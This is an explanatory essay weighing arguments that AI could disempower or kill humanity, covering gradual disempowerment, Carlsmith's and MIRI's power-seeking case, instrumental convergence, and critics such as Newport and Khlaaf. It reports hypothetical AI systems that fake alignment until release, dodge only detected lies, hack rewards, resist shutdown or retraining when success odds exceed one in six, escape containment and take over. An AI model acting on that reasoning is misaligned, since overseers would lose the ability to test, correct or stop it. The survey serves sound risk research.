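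The argument is plausible about the direction of the pressure but less convincing about how far it would go. Governments already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners are often among the best-treated groups in a democracy, largely because they vote. A defender could answer that pensioners have children who work and pay taxes, and that today's workers expect to retire. But the example shows that formal political power can protect people whose labour is no longer needed.

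Norway also complicates the comparison with oil states. It has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Countries that are already democratic when AI arrives might likewise keep their institutions, at least if they act before the last stages the argument describes, when people would have little bargaining power left.

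In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind treat technology as if it developed by itself and society gave way. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. In practice, people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise against it, and this often reverses historical trends. He finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

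Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect the companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that resist to lose ground to those that don't. This explains why opposition might fail, but not why it would be too weak to succeed anywhere. The polls from autumn 2026 already show widespread public support for slowing AI down, when few people had lost their jobs to it.

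But resistance would not necessarily make the outcome safe. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity". His objection is a reason to think a quiet, comfortable decline is less likely, but some of the alternatives are violent.

### Social breakdown

The computer scientist Toby Walsh has described a scenario of that more violent kind, in which society breaks down partly because of job losses. Institutions stop working in such a breakdown, whereas in the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, they may keep working very efficiently but no longer serve people.

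Jedlička summarises a related scenario developed by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which economic disruption combines with manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, surveillance and a general loss of trust. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they weaken it until it collapses irreversibly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler route, based on gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces workers who then cannot afford to survive.

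Some historical evidence suggests that unemployment can contribute to mass death. In Germany, mass unemployment helped bring the Nazis to power, and the war they started killed tens of millions of people. Unemployment was only one of many causes, however, and American institutions survived even though about a quarter of the country's workers had no job in 1933. Even the Second World War did not come close to ending the human species, so it is much easier to defend the claim that job losses could lead to millions of deaths than the claim that they could lead to extinction.

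An economy run by AI would also differ from a depression. In the 1930s factories stood idle, whereas AI would replace workers only if it could produce as much without them. There would be enough for everybody, and people would go hungry only if those who controlled the output did not share it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore concludes that much of managing this risk would be making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues ask what reason governments would have to do this once they no longer needed workers.

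### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to the extinction debate because it takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. Swoboda and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, Human Rights Watch's Frederike Kaltheuner and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, among others. They call this the Distraction Argument and set it out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

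- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It allows technology executives to dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it would not show that the extinction claim is false, since a real danger can distract people from another one.

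Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. AI executives have great influence over policy, but so did executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played down the dangers of their products.

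They found little evidence for the other two effects. Google's chief executive, for example, called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which suggests the company does not discuss only the distant future. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, removing biased text from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

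The Californian example is out of date, because the state has since enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk. Legislators now spend more time on such risks than they did at the time of Newsom's veto, but they have also shown that one state can pass both kinds of law. Another caveat is that one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Even if attention to present harms has grown, it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

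An experiment can address that last problem by comparing similar people who have and have not just read about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The participants then rated how concerned they were about various dangers.

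The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Across the experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

Hoes called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, in a statement quoted by *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post objects to the phrase but accepts the finding. Her apparent lack of sympathy for people who fear extinction makes the finding more credible, because it helps their case.

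The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction reduces fear of losing a job. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because the participants read only a few headlines. They also don't measure money or political time, which are limited. If a foundation moves $3 million of a $10 million budget from research on biased hiring software to research on extinction, the first field loses that money even if everyone at the foundation worries about bias as much as before. The Distraction Argument is most plausible about decisions of this kind, and testing it would require records of grants and legislation.

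Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction might therefore win more support by talking about employment, but that would help them only if the resulting laws dealt with both dangers. A law requiring independent tests before companies release a model might do so, but a tax to support unemployed truck drivers would leave the risk of extinction almost unchanged.

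## The case that misaligned AI could kill people at scale

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. The older and better-known argument for catastrophe is about systems that don't. Its main ideas come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set them out in 2008, and from Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made them famous. In outline, it runs:

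1. Developers will build AI agents that plan over long periods and surpass people in the abilities that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Training selects for behaviour, so the goals an agent acquires may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Whatever those goals are, avoiding shutdown and gaining power will usually help to achieve them.
4. Agents that seek power in this way could overcome human opposition.
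5. People would die in large numbers as a result.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives probably the most careful version. It has six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
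- Some of the agents people deploy seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- The problem grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

None of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument mentions deaths. Swoboda and colleagues say his scenario leads to extinction, but his conclusion does not require it. Like Ord, he counts some futures in which people survive as existential catastrophes.

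*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the boldest version of this case, concluding that everyone will die unless governments intervene.

### Building agents that surpass people

The agents in Carlsmith's argument outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect those plans. Such an agent could still be worse than most people at other tasks, such as folding laundry.

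The main reason to expect such agents is that they would be useful. A company looking for a new drug would want a system that responds sensibly to failed experiments and keeps working for months. MIRI argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. When an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish finds another and keeps playing to win. It does this without desires or emotions. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome.

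MIRI also sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, began with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, which no system can do for drug trials or diplomacy.

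Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that AI is already close to surpassing people in every field, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026). He wrote that AI systems no longer lack intelligence, but still lack specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that his clearest example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 160 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced two days before the essay that he had found the proof with Claude, and independent mathematicians reportedly consider it almost certainly valid. The proof would be strong evidence of mathematical ability, but weaker evidence about the abilities in premise 1, because a proof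 doesn't require a system to persuade anyone, earn money or outwit an opponent.

In 2021 Carlsmith also raised the doubt that companies might do most complicated work with collections of specialised tools, none of which plans. This now looks less likely. Wang, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, describes existing models as "general-purpose useful aides" with strong abilities as agents.

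### Acquiring the wrong goals

A training program adjusts the billions of numbers in a modern AI system until the system's behaviour scores well. Developers do not write a goal into the system, and training can end with any set of numbers that scores well. MIRI therefore describes AI systems as "grown", and quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

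The score can reward the wrong behaviour, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat race course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

The system may also learn the wrong goal even when the score rewards the right one, which is a failure of inner alignment. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. A system that learned to find the green arrow would score as well as one that learned to find the exit. The two would behave differently only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

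MIRI and Carlsmith both compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception and eat junk food. Carlsmith also describes a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which evolving creatures could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

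The comparison has limits because developers, unlike evolution, can notice a mistake and go back to correct it. MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and build on them, and that developers will have little chance to correct a mistake in a system powerful enough to stop them.

*Without specific countermeasures*, by Cotra, applies the worry to a plan that would need very little new technology. Developers would train one large network on many kinds of task, from programming to writing novels, and use human judgements to score it. She thinks this easiest path "likely leads to AI takeover", as the essay's full title says. A system trained on human approval could learn to do good work, or it could learn to do whatever people will approve of, which is different whenever people can't tell good work from bad.

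Carlsmith agrees with Legg that advanced systems will probably understand what people want, since this understanding makes them more capable. He worries about whether they will pursue what people want. MIRI compares a trained system to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. The tiger has learned what happens when it attacks, but it has not come to care about the trainer.

Tests may not distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones. If a misaligned system understands that being released would help it achieve its goals, it has a reason to behave well until then. Suppose half of all candidate systems are aligned, the other half behave well only until release, and both kinds pass every test. After a thousand tests, the chance that a given system is aligned is still 50%. Penalising bad behaviour may not help either. Carlsmith points out that a system punished for lying might learn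 to avoid only the lies that people detect.

This is the most pessimistic case, and it assumes that no test can tell the two kinds apart. Carlsmith thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He also expects developers to reject obviously misaligned systems, because they would be useless. The danger comes from systems that are both useful and misaligned. He imagines chimpanzees bred to be much more intelligent than people, which design vaccines in return for food. In a pandemic, people would find it very hard not to use them, even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance.

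### Orthogonality

Many people expect a highly intelligent system to work out for itself that killing people is wrong. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Carlsmith suggests imagining a program built to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to discover that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty.

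*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) traces Bostrom's view to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that reason can serve any end. It contrasts this view with the hope of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer that the ability to reason might lead to moral insight. Their hope is reassuring only if the insight also changes what a system does.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a general intelligence would be able to think critically about its own final goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence must be able to do this, because by definition it surpasses people in virtually every domain. But it might still not change its goals, because it would need a standard to judge them by, and the standard it already has is those same goals.

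*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It calls scenarios in which an AI turns the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. It argues that the two evolved together in living things, and that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may well be true of animals, but values that evolved with intelligence can still be dangerous to others, as a tiger's are to deer. The case for catastrophe requires only that an AI's values differ from human ones, which could happen even if intelligence always came with some values.

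The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it may sound. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version, in which nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, in which each combination is possible in some environment. For instance, if a powerful neighbour destroyed every intelligent system with a cruel goal, the strong version would be false, but the weak one could still be true. Carlsmith adds that even if every combination is possible, intelligence and good values might usually go together in practice. The thesis therefore removes a reason to be confident that an intelligent system will have good goals, but evidence that it will have bad ones has to come from how developers train it.

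### Instrumental convergence

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have the same instrumental goals. Suppose one AI system's only goal is to list as many prime numbers as possible, and another's is to grow as many roses as possible. Their developers plan to shut both down tonight. Each system could accept this or try to prevent it, perhaps by copying itself to another computer. If the attempt succeeds, the system can work for ten more years. If it fails, the developers shut the system down anyway and destroy two years' worth of its output, by deleting the primes or digging up the roses.

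Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, G the output gained if it does, and L the output lost if it fails. Judged only by its own goal, each system does better to resist if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If p is 20%, the expected gain is 2 years of output and the expected loss is 1.6 years, so both systems do better to resist shutdown. Their goals, primes and roses, are unrelated, but shutdown would reduce the output of both, so each has a reason to resist even without a survival instinct.

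If p is only 10%, the expected gain is 1 year and the expected loss is 1.8 years, so both do better to accept shutdown. Resisting becomes the better choice once p exceeds one in six, or about 17%. A system could therefore cooperate while it is weak and resist once it is stronger, without any change in its goal. This is why MIRI thinks that good behaviour in weak systems reveals little about strong ones. Developers could discourage resistance by making it less likely to succeed and by increasing what the system loses if it fails.

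Resisting shutdown or modification doesn't help every goal. A system that only has to book a flight by this evening gains nothing from ten more years of operation. A system whose goal is to grow roses would get more of them by letting its developers replace it with a better rose grower. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent might even benefit from changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, since others may respond to its goals.

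The same reasoning applies to instrumental goals other than avoiding shutdown. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Omohundro, lists four: keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose goal is to grow roses will grow fewer of them if it is retrained to grow tulips, so it has a reason to resist retraining.

One objection is that people have goals too, and most of them do not try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that most people lack the opportunity. Few try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and usually fails, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He accepts that a system might pursue a bad goal without seeking power. For example, an AI running an electricity grid might wrongly send all the power to one town during storms, but never consider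 hacking into other computers to do it better. He thinks it is hard to build a capable planner that reliably overlooks such options, but he also says this part of the argument is one of the places where abstract concepts are most likely to mislead.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, establishes a strong enough version of it. It is easy to show that power would be useful to many agents, but the argument for catastrophe requires that they actually seek it and keep seeking it until people have lost control. An AI that grows roses, for example, might get all the land it can use by renting a few farms.

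Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but doubts that it can predict much. To predict that an agent will choose the option with more power, we have to know which option that is, and the answer often depends on the agent's goal. A thousand computers would be more useful to the system that lists primes, and a thousand hectares of land to the one that grows roses. The problem mostly disappears if one option is control of everything, since that includes both. Tarsney therefore finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This makes the third premise more convincing for extremely capable systems than for ordinary ones.

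### Overcoming human opposition

MIRI compares a superintelligence, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing nearly two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

Developing technology takes experiments as well as thought, however. If a weapon takes one year of thought and one year of experiments, thinking ten thousand times faster reduces the total from two years to just over one. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but argues that good planning and simulation can replace many of them, and that very small machines or engineered microbes would allow quicker ones. How far this is possible depends on physical and biological limits that the comparison with a nation of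 scientists leaves out.

MIRI also compares the contest to a chess game against Stockfish, which any human would lose. But chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. Even the best chess program can lose if it starts without most of its pieces. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would first make itself indispensable or undetectable, then pursue several plans at once, only one of which has to work. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But in practice a failed attempt would probably alert people and make the next one harder.

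In Carlsmith's scenario, many AI systems, each better than people at some important things, might leave people powerless even while competing with one another. He does not assume a single system that can do anything. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how people run the world even though no single human rules it. He also lists what could hold such systems back. They would need to get money, computers and human helpers, mostly without attracting attention, and they would face better defences than today's, some run by other AI systems.

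He thinks people might well correct the problem. Early failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. But they might also prompt repairs that hide the fault, and careless developers could continue after careful ones stopped. Governments can also fail to solve a problem long after it is identified, as they have with climate change since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

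How much time people have to correct problems matters a great deal. When MIRI's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *The problem*, one commenter objected that it relies on very rapid progress. The commenter argued that if people had three years to work with near-human systems before superintelligence arrived, the likelihood of a takeover would be much harder to judge. Carlsmith considers rapid progress more dangerous, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

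### From loss of control to deaths

If AI systems did take control, people would not necessarily die. Advocates describe three main ways in which they might:

- **Removing a threat.** People could try to shut the systems down, or build a rival with different goals. Killing them would prevent both.
- **Taking resources.** Land, water, sunlight and energy keep people alive, but are also useful for almost any other goal.
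- **Side effects of industry.** Machines that build more machines could multiply until their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable, which MIRI thinks could take only a few months.

The argument does not require an AI to hate people. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking. Soares told CNN that the systems would only need to have a goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to care about people. Scripps News quotes him as saying that such systems would by default turn the world into "a configuration that we cannot survive".

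Some optimists reply that the systems would do better to trade with people. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day to an AI system, and the land that feeds this person could hold solar panels worth 5. The system would gain more by taking the land, and the law of comparative advantage doesn't cover a partner who can do that. MIRI also notes that horses lost their jobs after the car was invented.

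A stronger reply is that such systems would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that if AI systems had complete power and no motive to spare people, everyone would die. But he estimates that sparing them would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and would reduce the resources they could eventually obtain, mostly from space, by well under a billionth. A system that gave human survival even a millionth of the weight of its other goals would therefore value it a thousand times as much as the resources it gave up.

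Training might leave a system with a slight concern for people. Greenblatt also suggests that aliens the system met later might offer it something in return for sparing people, as might distant agents it could never contact but whose side of a bargain it could predict. These ideas are very speculative. Even a system with some concern for people might let them die if it was in a great hurry, was racing other AI systems, or neglected something so minor. Or it might keep them in a shelter while its factories boiled the oceans.

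Greenblatt then estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A motive to kill people or forcibly alter them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not caused extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

He estimates that if an AI takeover happened, the chance of extinction would be around 25% and the average share of people killed would be around 50%, or more than 4 billion people at today's population. That average includes the extinction cases. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, these estimates would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

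Greenblatt says his figures are guesses. He gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that such a motive would be enough. Together these imply about a 70% chance that people would survive the industrial expansion. A reader who replied to Redwood Research put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers skilled enough to make a system care about people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and keeping his 80%, lowers the chance of survival from about 70% to 12%.

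Nobody has evidence that would settle which guess is closer. People's treatment of other species supports both sides, since they spend money to save pandas but have wiped out many animals that would have been cheap to protect. The case for mass death does not rest entirely on this point, because a system might kill billions to gain control even if it then had no reason to kill the rest. Greenblatt thinks more people would die if the systems were less powerful, because it would be harder for them to win without killing people. A takeover would therefore probably be extremely deadly, but it is much less clear that nobody would survive.

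### What different advocates claim

MIRI and Soares make the strongest claim. The "it" in the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. They say the result would be the same whether a company or an army built the system, in a democracy or a dictatorship. An estimate that high requires all five premises to be very likely, including the disputed step from takeover to extinction.

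Carlsmith claims much less. He found a "disturbingly substantive chance" that AI will permanently disempower humanity within many people's lifetimes. He put that chance at about 5% by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10%. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which someone can agree with while thinking extinction is unlikely.

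Wang finds it "hard to imagine" that people could control AI that improves itself without limits, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. In the passages that TheWrap and The Free Press Journal report, he doesn't predict that people will die. He argues against a "handover" of society to AI and believes that a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, complained that Wang did not suggest that Meta should slow down or that governments should intervene.

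| Who | Claim | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and Soares | Everyone dies by default | Yes |
| Carlsmith | A substantial chance of permanent disempowerment | No, only agents that surpass people at some tasks that confer power |
| Greenblatt | If AI takes over, about half of people die on average | No, and weaker systems might kill more |
| Bengio and the other signatories | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | The statement does not specify |
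| Wang | People may lose control | Yes, or self-improvement without limits |

Good evidence that superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, would therefore undermine MIRI's and Wang's claims. It would not undermine Carlsmith's, because a group of AI agents could take power from people without being better than them at everything.

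## The case that the extinction argument fails

Critics have attacked most steps of the case that misaligned AI could kill people at scale. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines the case as a sequence of three steps: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. An objection has more effect if it refutes a step than if it only makes the step less likely. For example, if an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 33% chance. Showing that one step is impossible reduces this to zero, while lowering one step from 80% to 20% reduces it to 8%.

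| Objection | What it attacks | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to build superintelligence | The claim that people will build agents that surpass them | No risk from superintelligence if it is impossible, otherwise a later risk |
| Nobody can test the claim | The evidence for the argument as a whole | A risk of unknown size |
| The philosophy is unsound | The claims that intelligent systems can have bad goals and will seek power | No risk from misalignment if intelligence guarantees good conduct, otherwise a lower risk |
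| AI is a normal technology | The claim that AI could gain power faster than people could respond | A lower and later risk |
| The danger is people | The priority that researchers give to AI takeover | The same risk, with a different way to reduce it |

Even if all five were right, people could still use AI to kill large numbers of other people.

### Nobody knows how to build superintelligence

Two days after Coxon announced his resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport denied that OpenAI or Anthropic could build the systems their employees fear. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He thinks they may be impossible and, if not, are many technical innovations away. In his view, making language models larger would not be nearly enough.

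Newport points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that drive cars or predict the shapes of proteins, have little to do with language models, so progress in chatbots is not the same as progress in AI. He says AI companies claim that their models will work out how to reach superintelligence, and so avoid explaining it themselves. He considers this a science fiction idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss disaster without engaging with technical details.

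Newport is right that nobody has a design for superintelligence. But developers did not have a design for a program that writes software either. They trained large networks on text and found that the networks could write software. When abilities come from training, the lack of a design is only weak evidence that an ability is far away.

The record of 2026 shows rapid progress at the work that AI companies themselves do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect much of it:

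- Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time. Models from 2025 had managed 50%.
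- On problems that involve making a program run better, recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on them. They still fail most complex debugging problems.

Two of these results come from Anthropic's reports about its own products, and more lines of code do not always mean more useful work. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarises a less favourable result from August 2026. Early evidence from two case studies suggests that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

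Whether AI can take over its own improvement matters more than any single score. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, turn the idea that Newport dismisses into something people can measure. Their model has a loop with three stages:

1. More research effort leads to better algorithms, which need less computing power to produce a model of a given standard.
2. With better algorithms, the same computing power produces a more capable model.
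3. A more capable model adds to the research effort.

They ask whether the loop would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Suppose research effort rises by 1%. By their estimate, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about 1% too, which adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. If each full point raises research effort by s per cent, one trip round the loop adds 0.065 × s per cent to the effort. To sustain itself, the loop must return at least the 1% that started it:

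0.065 × s > 1, so s must be above about 15

Nobody has measured s directly. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. The result is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

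With a gain of 9% per point, the original 1% returns as about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and keeps shrinking. Including the original 1%, all the rounds would add up to about 2.4%. On these figures, AI already speeds up its own development considerably, but the gains do not compound without limit.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, so the true figure for this period may be even lower than 9%. But they also think the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They stress that the data are poor and that the model could be wrong. Progress may also face limits that more intelligence alone would not remove, such as a shortage of computers for experiments. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

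I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. AI might also improve very quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but much more slowly at diplomacy or biology.

However, companies might reach superintelligence without a self-sustaining loop if they can keep adding researchers and computing power for long enough. Claude gained its 16 points because companies kept adding both, during a period when the loop was apparently too weak to sustain itself.

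Forecasts are a poor substitute for measurements here, partly because they cover different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict, because such a system could be too slow or expensive to speed up that growth.

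Newport attributes the Hugging Face break-in to negligence. He compares OpenAI to a company that puts a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping one will win a race. If the companies do not change, he expects more such incidents, but "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the incident, was far more alarmed. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an impression rather than a measurement. She and Newport could both be partly right, since negligence could let a dangerous system escape.

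Newport's objection damages MIRI's argument much more than Carlsmith's, which does not depend on superintelligence. Even in MIRI's argument, the risk would be zero only if superintelligence were impossible, and Newport says only that nobody knows whether it is possible. His case is mainly a reason to expect superintelligence later than Coxon does.

### Nobody can test the claim

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the extinction claim is not scientific. A scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it false. Scripps News quotes her as saying that science requires this "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

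Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, which limits how an AI agent could reach the controls. Soares replies that he is worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. An advocate could answer any other practical obstacle by saying that something far more intelligent than people would find a way round it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this "handwaving". He accepts it in casual conversation but thinks laws need measurable evidence.

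Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks people who predict catastrophe to set out the pathways to it and the assumptions behind their figures.

Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone or leave everyone alive, and the requirement of falsifiability does not determine which claim people should act on. It also matters who has the burden of proof. Someone who wants to publish a scientific result has to provide evidence for it. In the same way, a company that wants to open a nuclear power station has to show that the station is safe, and the regulator does not first have to prove that it will explode.

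Engineers do not need a meltdown to learn whether a reactor is dangerous. They test the pumps and valves, then calculate what would happen if several failed together. The extinction argument also has parts that people can examine separately:

| Step | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will rapidly improve itself | Gains in capability keep adding too little to research effort to sustain an acceleration |
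| Training produces unintended goals | Systems do what their developers intended in unfamiliar situations, even when they seem unobserved |
| Different goals lead to power-seeking | Systems with very different tasks accept shutdown, and still accept it as they become more capable |
| AI could overcome human opposition | Increasingly capable agents keep failing at the parts people can test safely, such as escaping from a closed environment |
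| A takeover would kill people | No observation that anyone could make in advance |

Cunningham and colleagues have already devised a numerical test for the first step, and the evidence suggests that AI was still below the threshold in mid-2026. Researchers can also test how systems respond to shutdown. The last step is harder to test because it depends on what a system would do after people could no longer stop it. Khlaaf's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that everyone will die than against the claim that AI systems will seek power.

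Advocates can also weaken a test by counting only one of its results as evidence. MIRI thinks that good behaviour in weak systems reveals little about strong ones. But anyone who treats a failed test as a warning must also find a pass somewhat reassuring. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a system is misaligned, then runs a test that 60% of misaligned systems and 20% of aligned systems would fail. A failure raises the chance of misalignment to 75%, and a pass lowers it to 33%.

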